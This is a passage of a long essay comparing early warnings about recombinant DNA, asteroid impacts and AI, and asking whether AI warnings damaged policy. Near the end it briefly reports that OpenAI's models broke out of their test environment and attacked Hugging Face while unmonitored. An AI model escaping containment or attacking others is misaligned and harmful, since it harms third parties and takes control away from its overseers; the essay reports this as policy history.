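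NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, but it had no such power over private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, some of which would have licensed laboratories or banned the research pending a risk assessment. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

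### The fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Genetic engineering faced its hardest political test in Cambridge, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, warned that scientists might make something that "slips beyond control", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976.

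Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, an activist group that opposed the research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA, so they listened to 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council made almost all of their recommendations law the next month, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

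Many scientists had feared this kind of public fight, but it delayed the riskier experiments for only about half a year. The rules did not drive away business either. In 1981 the council extended them to private firms, while a new company, Biogen, was planning to move to the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that Biogen's officials had said they would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines.

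The Boston area, including Cambridge, now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation helped make the industry possible. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains that lenders and property developers wanted to know what the rules would be before they paid for laboratories. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, also think the ordinance, then the strictest in the country, unexpectedly anchored the industry. The rules clearly did not do much harm, but it is hard to tell how much they helped, because companies had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT in any case.

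### Why NIH could relax the rules

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the K-12 strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978, which let anyone propose further changes for its advisory committee to debate in public. By Talbot's account, NIH then changed the rules about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used.

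In 1981 two scientists, one of whom had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The next year the advisory committee voted 17–3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

Some of the reassuring evidence came from animal experiments. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, injected mice with the DNA of a virus and found it 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus. Animals that ate the DNA did not become infected.

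Susan Wright, a historian critical of NIH, accuses scientists of softening a different safety test for political reasons. The magazine Grist quotes a transcript in which one of them called the planning "molecular politics, not molecular biology". It also reports that some test animals developed tumours. If scientists chose a test because it was likely to give a reassuring result, that result deserves less trust. But the case for relaxing the rules no longer depends on that test, because by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported no demonstrated hazard.

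### Scientists who regretted the alarm

Watson called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter and thought the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". He titled a 1978 text *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. In a later interview, he said scientists had to wait about two years for most of the work and four years for experiments with cancer viruses.

The link between the warning and the harm is clearer here than with grey goo, because the signatories asked for a delay and got one. Berg himself was left with little time for research, and in 1977 he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". David Baltimore, another signatory, still thought in 2025 that things would have been "a lot worse" if they had kept quiet. He may be right, since the lawyers at Asilomar expected outsiders to step in. But the letter and the meeting had also drawn Congress's attention,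 so the scientists were partly protecting themselves from a reaction they had helped to cause.

The delay did not ruin the field. By January 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. That October, Boyer's company Genentech went public and its shares immediately doubled. Berg learned the same day that he had won a Nobel Prize.

### What Asilomar left out

*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) notes that the organisers of the Asilomar meeting confined it to accidents and left out deliberate misuse. Governments had recently agreed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge programme to make them. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant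 DNA for biological warfare because it thought the treaty was broad enough. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from its early days, thinks people exaggerated the danger of accidents and ignored terrorism.

A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on the main technique. Cobb thinks the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving if the public had known. A patent application later made the British balloon experiment look self-serving in the same way.

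Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter saying that scientists should not make these decisions without the public. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the participants were performing responsibility by announcing their own restraint before anybody could impose it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks this kind of self-regulation wins scientists some freedom in the short run but eventually makes people distrust them. This effect is hard to test, because people distrust scientists for many other reasons. In Cambridge, ordinary residents studied the question for months and reached nearly the same answer as the experts, so the scientists probably had less to fear from the public than they thought.

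About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and Indigenous people as well as biologists. Michael Imperiale, one of the biologists, told NPR that it was appropriate to leave the decisions to experts in 1975, when very few people could do the work. He no longer thinks researchers alone should decide (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025).

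Participants at the wider meeting found it harder to agree than those in 1975, who had reached a decision partly because they considered a narrow question. The wider meeting produced 27 statements, each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. The organisers had wanted to discuss experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but the subject hardly came up. So inviting more people did not guarantee that they would discuss the most difficult question.

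### Astronomers and the "giggle factor"

Asteroids are a very different danger because nobody creates them. For years, astronomers who talked about an impact had to overcome what they called the "giggle factor", the tendency of officials and reporters to laugh. NASA held a workshop on the hazard in 1981 but never published the report.

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. Congress then asked NASA to study how to find such objects and how to stop them. NASA gave the two questions to separate groups.

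The group that studied detection published the *Spaceguard Survey* in 1992, naming it after a project in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It proposed six telescopes to photograph the same patches of sky repeatedly. An asteroid moves against the background of stars from one picture to the next, and a few observations are enough to start calculating its orbit. Astronomers can then predict its path for decades. The group expected to find more than 90 per cent of the dangerous asteroids over a kilometre wide within 25 years. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

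Astronomers at the time thought that an asteroid large enough to kill a quarter of humanity struck about once in 500,000 years. With 5.5 billion people alive, that is an average of about 2,750 deaths a year. The whole survey would cost about $12 million a year, or roughly $4,400 for each expected death. But finding an asteroid saves people only if somebody can deflect it or evacuate the people at risk.

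### Why astronomers distrusted the weapons scientists

The group that studied interception met at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in January 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Some weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, were keen on using nuclear explosions to deflect asteroids. Many astronomers suspected that the laboratories were looking for a new enemy to justify their budgets, and newspapers joked about the same thing.

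A nuclear explosion may be the only way to deflect a large asteroid at short notice, so the proposal was not foolish. But Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Large impacts are so rare that the deflection system might be more dangerous than the asteroids, even if the chance of misuse were small.

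The *Spaceguard* astronomers avoided this problem by asking for telescopes first. Nobody needed to build an interceptor until the search found an asteroid on course to hit Earth, and there would probably be decades to build one after that. People who distrusted the weapons laboratories could still support the search.

### Search targets and the DART test

In July 1994 astronomers watched the pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. After that, the idea of an impact on Earth was much harder to laugh at. A congressional committee asked NASA for a search plan, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that target about two years late.

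In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by 2025. The field was respected but poorly funded at first, and for most of the 2000s NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search. NASA plans a 2027 launch for a space telescope designed to find these asteroids.

On 26 September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids without nuclear weapons. In the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), it crashed a spacecraft weighing about 580 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit the larger asteroid. The crash shortened this by 33 minutes, although NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

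The spacecraft hit at about 6.1 kilometres a second. If it had simply stuck to Dimorphos, which weighs roughly 4.3 billion kilograms, it would have changed the asteroid's speed by

(580 × 6,100) / 4,300,000,000 ≈ 0.0008 metres a second

or 0.8 millimetres a second. The measured change was about 2.7 millimetres a second, because the crash threw rock back into space and the recoil gave Dimorphos an extra push.

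A small push is enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if it comes early. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second puts it about 3,000 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been after ten years, if it travels in a straight line. On an orbit around the Sun, the shift can be about three times as large, which is more than the Earth's radius, because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. The same push a year before the impact would move the asteroid less than 1,000 kilometres.

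### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide and large enough to devastate a city, in December 2024. By late January 2025 NASA gave it more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. NASA raised the estimate to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and had lowered it to 0.004 per cent six days later.

The rise did not mean the early calculations were wrong. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to almost nothing. Most alerts of this kind will therefore look more worrying before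 they go away.

Astronomers had learned to explain this after an embarrassing episode in 1998, when they announced that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and ruled out the impact a day later. The next year they adopted a ten-point scale for describing such risks to the public. In 2025 they published each new estimate as it changed, and when the alert ended, it looked like the result of better measurements rather than a retraction.

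### What protected the two fields, and what AI shares

Berg and his co-signatories were leaders of the field they were warning about, and some had invented its methods. Nobody could plausibly tell a funder that they were not real scientists, as Smalley came close to doing with Drexler. Warnings about AI have the same advantage, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to create modern AI, have warned of catastrophe. But how well standing protects people also depends on what they ask for. Sagan was eminent too, and he lost some of his standing by tying his nuclear winter model to a demand for disarmament, whereas the 1974 signatories asked their colleagues to postpone particular experiments.

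The risks were also measurable, which is only partly true of AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and biologists could check whether bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Biologists were lucky that most of them used the same strain of *E. coli*, K-12, so one finding about it could free most of the field from restrictions. Researchers can test an AI model too, but the result may not apply to the next one, and companies replace their models too often for one finding to have the same effect.

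A cheap first step for AI would be to pay for independent testing and require companies to report serious incidents, which is the closest equivalent to the *Spaceguard* telescopes. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could support both measures, just as people who disliked nuclear interceptors could support a search. A general pause would be harder than it was for genetic engineering. In 1974 there were no products and only a few laboratories, so a delay of some months cost relatively little. AI companies would lose a great deal of money by stopping, and each would worry that its competitors had not stopped. Cobb concludes from biotechnology that people should debate a technology before large financial interests are involved, but it is too late to do that for most of AI.

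Rules that can be loosened are the easiest feature to copy. A legislature could write a general duty into law and let a public committee revise the technical details every few months, as NIH did. The committee would need the power to tighten the rules too, because evidence may show that AI is more dangerous than expected. It would also need a way to enforce them. NIH paid for most of the research it regulated, but no single funder has similar leverage over AI companies, so voluntary guidelines would probably be weaker than the 1976 guidelines were.

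Advocates should not copy Asilomar's decision to leave out deliberate misuse. A containment rule helps against a careless scientist but does nothing about a government with a secret weapons programme. Similarly, an AI company's safety tests do nothing about somebody who steals the model and removes its safeguards.

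## Whether early warnings about AI have damaged AI policy

AI has had its own early warnings since 2019, when OpenAI declined to release a program that wrote plausible text. Many researchers ridiculed that decision. In 2023 critics accused the organisers of a public letter of fearmongering, and by mid-2025 the British and American governments had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. Then in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slowdown.

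### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

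The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld it, along with the training data and code, and released a version about 8 per cent of the size. Its staff feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. They wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision", called the decision an experiment, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. They hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss when research is too risky to publish.

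Little of this caution reached the headlines. EFF, a digital rights group, cited one, "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and asked for public education instead of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* also quotes the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the results early but no researcher he knew had seen the large model. OpenAI's representatives said they were worried about text generators in general and simply weren't certain that this one was harmless.

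The reaction depended on the audience. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics who worked on language were largely hostile, and that some of them thought GPT-2 was nothing special. People in AI policy mostly approved, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a retrospective from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ridicule did not stop Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, from testifying to Congress that June.

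OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI reviewed the policy after six months and concluded that both the staged release and its partnerships with outside researchers were worth repeating. OpenAI was judging its own decision, but others had also found some value in it. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, reproduced the model and planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and other researchers.

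The feared wave of fake news had not arrived by November. The delayed release probably didn't prevent it, because several other people had reproduced the work in whole or in part. GPT-2 was also too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist. If OpenAI's real worry was where text generators were heading, the warning was reasonable, but OpenAI issued it about a model that could not confirm it.

People now often remember the episode as the headlines described it. The Decoder's 2026 article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* begins by saying that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The article compares GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Clark and Dario Amodei, who had both signed the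 GPT-2 announcement, were by then at Anthropic.

Anthropic had much better evidence that its model was dangerous than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model managed two in several hundred attempts. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected the caution was justified this time. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Anthropic's programme to use the model for defence.

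If the warning about GPT-2 had discredited later ones, these companies would have had an easy excuse to stay away. They didn't stay away, probably because their own engineers could check the flaws. Outsiders still had some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

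### The 2023 letter and the extinction statement

The next warnings were about AI as a whole. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, legal liability for harm and ways of marking AI-generated text and images. The letter has collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

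Some of the strongest objections came from researchers whom the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including marking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* instead proposes regulating the companies deploying AI now, through transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

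In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This was a practical problem, because a limit cannot be enforced until it is defined.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The statement contained no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about a pause could still sign it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing,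 but the statement itself did not mention this.

A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Otherwise, it argued, the danger was less urgent than war or climate change. But a danger can be worth preparing for before it is close. Congress, for example, paid astronomers to search for asteroids when nobody knew of one on course to hit the Earth.

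*Nature* took up the objection that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that doomsday talk makes AI look all-powerful, which encourages countries to race to develop it and investors to fund it, and so weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Maynard and Dudley later made a similar complaint about White House consultations.

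*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into three steps: investment in AI rose, the talk caused the rise, and the extra investment drew effort away from those harms. The second step looks weak, because the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. But critics can drop that step and argue more directly that people have limited attention.

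### Testing the distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, whom they split at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present problems such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

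The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparently significant results at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The adjusted *P* value corrects for this, and a value below 0.05 conventionally indicates a real effect.

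| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
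| Seriousness of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. The only hint that they distracted people from present harms came in the second study, where people who had read them rated those harms as less serious. The third study was partly an attempt to repeat that result with a larger sample, and the effect disappeared. Every group in the third study considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* mentions biased decisions and job losses among participants' greatest worries.

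The third study is the closest thing to a replication so far, but the same team ran it. The experiments are still good evidence that reading about extinction does not make an ordinary person stop caring about bias. They didn't test whether months of such coverage would have a different effect. The participants had also lived through a year of news about the 2023 letter and statement, so if that coverage had already changed their priorities, it would have changed the control group's too.

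A larger gap is that survey respondents can worry more about everything at once, but a legislature that spends a week on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to institutions, funding and regulators.

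Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the warnings did affect institutions. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center also helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for advanced models and made companies liable for harm. Critics said bills like this steered American debate towards speculative threats.

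These examples show that politicians heard the warning, but not that it made them neglect anything else. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, and much of it covers present uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also credit J. D. Vance's ties to technology investors with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but that is hard to reconcile with what Vance said about AI safety as vice president.

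Their own research reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support and little interest in who owns AI or how people use it. That criticism of the papers is fair, but the review left out books, blogs and government reports, where most of the debate takes place. To find out whether present harms lost attention, somebody would have to count hearings, grants and enforcement staff before and after May 2023.

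Experts also disagree about which AI risks deserve attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts chose, from a list of 24, the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choices would have given each area 12.5 per cent. With opinion this divided, almost any warning will look like a distraction to most of the experts.

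### Signs of stigma in 2024 and 2025

Extinction from AI was a respectable subject in the autumn of 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, notes that people had discussed it in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The tone had changed by 2024, when a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did accept that catastrophe could not be ruled out, so its judgement was milder than the word "exaggerated" suggests.

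The change was clearest in February 2025, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that policymakers there moved away from existential risk and tended to dismiss it as speculative. Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Officials also used "Doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

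Both governments also renamed their testing bodies. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials evidently thought the word "safety" had become a liability, which looks like stigma, but their new instructions covered some of the gravest dangers. The British government said its institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre was to look at cybersecurity and at biological and chemical weapons.

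The British decision gives some support to the distraction argument, because a government told a public body to study catastrophic misuse instead of bias, as Mitchell and Gebru had feared. But ministers presented the change as a matter of national security, and nobody has shown that the letter or the extinction statement caused it.

The decision also makes it harder to argue that talk of extinction discredited AI policy. If it had, campaigners on bias and labour conditions should have gained, because they had kept their distance from such talk. They lost ground at the same time, and the new US administration was hostile both to them and to the people warning of extinction. A change of government, competition with China and lobbying by AI companies explain these setbacks better than anything the signatories wrote in 2023. As with nanotechnology, the stigma seems to have attached more to the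 words than to the work, and both institutes went on testing models under their new names.

Ridicule may still have done harm that is harder to see. An official who expects colleagues to laugh at a subject might never raise it, and the minutes would not show the omission. Astronomers faced the same problem for years with the "giggle factor".

### The change in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for something similar, but no one paused.

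Polls from that autumn showed widespread concern about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults said development was too fast and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Our World in Data (November 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

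President Trump moved more hesitantly, dropping his claim that there was nothing to worry about but accepting little of what the advocates wanted. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

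A resignation from Anthropic and an attack on the AI company Hugging Face had brought the subject to public attention by mid-September, according to *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's own models carried out the attack after breaking out of the environment where OpenAI was testing them. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the attack set off a global debate about AI safety.

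### What moved opinion

Early advocates can't take much credit for public concern in 2026, because it was already high in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. Quinnipiac's figure of 73 per cent came from a different question, so the rise may mean very little. The 2023 poll also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the pause letter, so it isn't clear from the poll which of them had alarmed people.

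The bigger change was among company heads and officials, and new capabilities explain part of it. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, as saying that he and his colleagues had found AI-written security reports funny because so many were wrong, until the reports abruptly improved about a month before he spoke. He saw the improvement himself and did not need an advocate to persuade him. The 1,100 employees also worked with the newest models, so they had better information than the public about what was coming.

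Incidents probably mattered more to people outside the industry. The Hugging Face attack was a real event with a named victim, so it could not be dismissed as a thought experiment. But it did not convince everyone at once. Trump used the word "hoax" after the attack had become widely known. Politicians facing midterm elections in November had reason to notice that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast.

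The advocates had most influence over how people understood the incident. According to the *Times* report, two OpenAI employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible. The attack might otherwise have looked like bad luck, but the warning allowed critics such as Marcus to accuse the company of recklessness. The employees' warning, unlike the 2023 letter, was narrow and internal, and it identified a fixable fault.

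### Whether entering early helped

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that it was not too early to set up institutions, noting that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Events since then partly support him. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, so both governments had some technical staff when models began to attack real companies. Otherwise, they might have had to start hiring during the crisis.

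The advocates also had proposals ready. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for outside audits, new regulators and a pause of at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The two plans are clearly similar, although audits and delays are standard tools in other industries and Amodei could have thought of them without the letter. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

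Critics of early warnings about AI think they wasted public goodwill. The Next Web warned in 2019 that false stories about a "too dangerous" AI hurt research, damage trust in the media and distort politicians' views. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for campaigning organisations, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in recommending a new approach.

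Their claim is about action, and people can find a warning credible without acting on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk about existential risk at Harvard. The median audience member put the risk from advanced AI, if people developed it unimpeded, at 50 per cent before the talk and 70 per cent afterwards. People who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. The audience had chosen to attend and started from a very high estimate, but frank talk of extinction evidently didn't put them off.

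Mobilisation may have improved since then. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in autumn 2025, calls for a ban on building AI far more capable than people until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter, though its demand is stronger. Signing takes a minute, so this is weak evidence of sustained effort. A "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in July 2026 is slightly better evidence.

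Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack in support of their view. Those who thought the advocates had picked the wrong danger can point to an ordinary security failure at a company in a hurry, which stricter rules for existing products might have prevented. The advocates can call it a small example of what they warned about in 2023, systems that even their creators could not reliably control. Both descriptions are accurate, and the same measures, such as better monitoring during tests, would address both concerns.

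I think the early warnings lost OpenAI some respect among researchers in 2019 and gave opponents an easy target in 2025, but the case that they damaged AI policy is weak. Officials who mocked "doomers" had other reasons to oppose regulation, and researchers who stuck to present harms did no better with those officials. The strongest remaining complaint is that Britain's testing institute dropped work on bias but kept work on catastrophic misuse.
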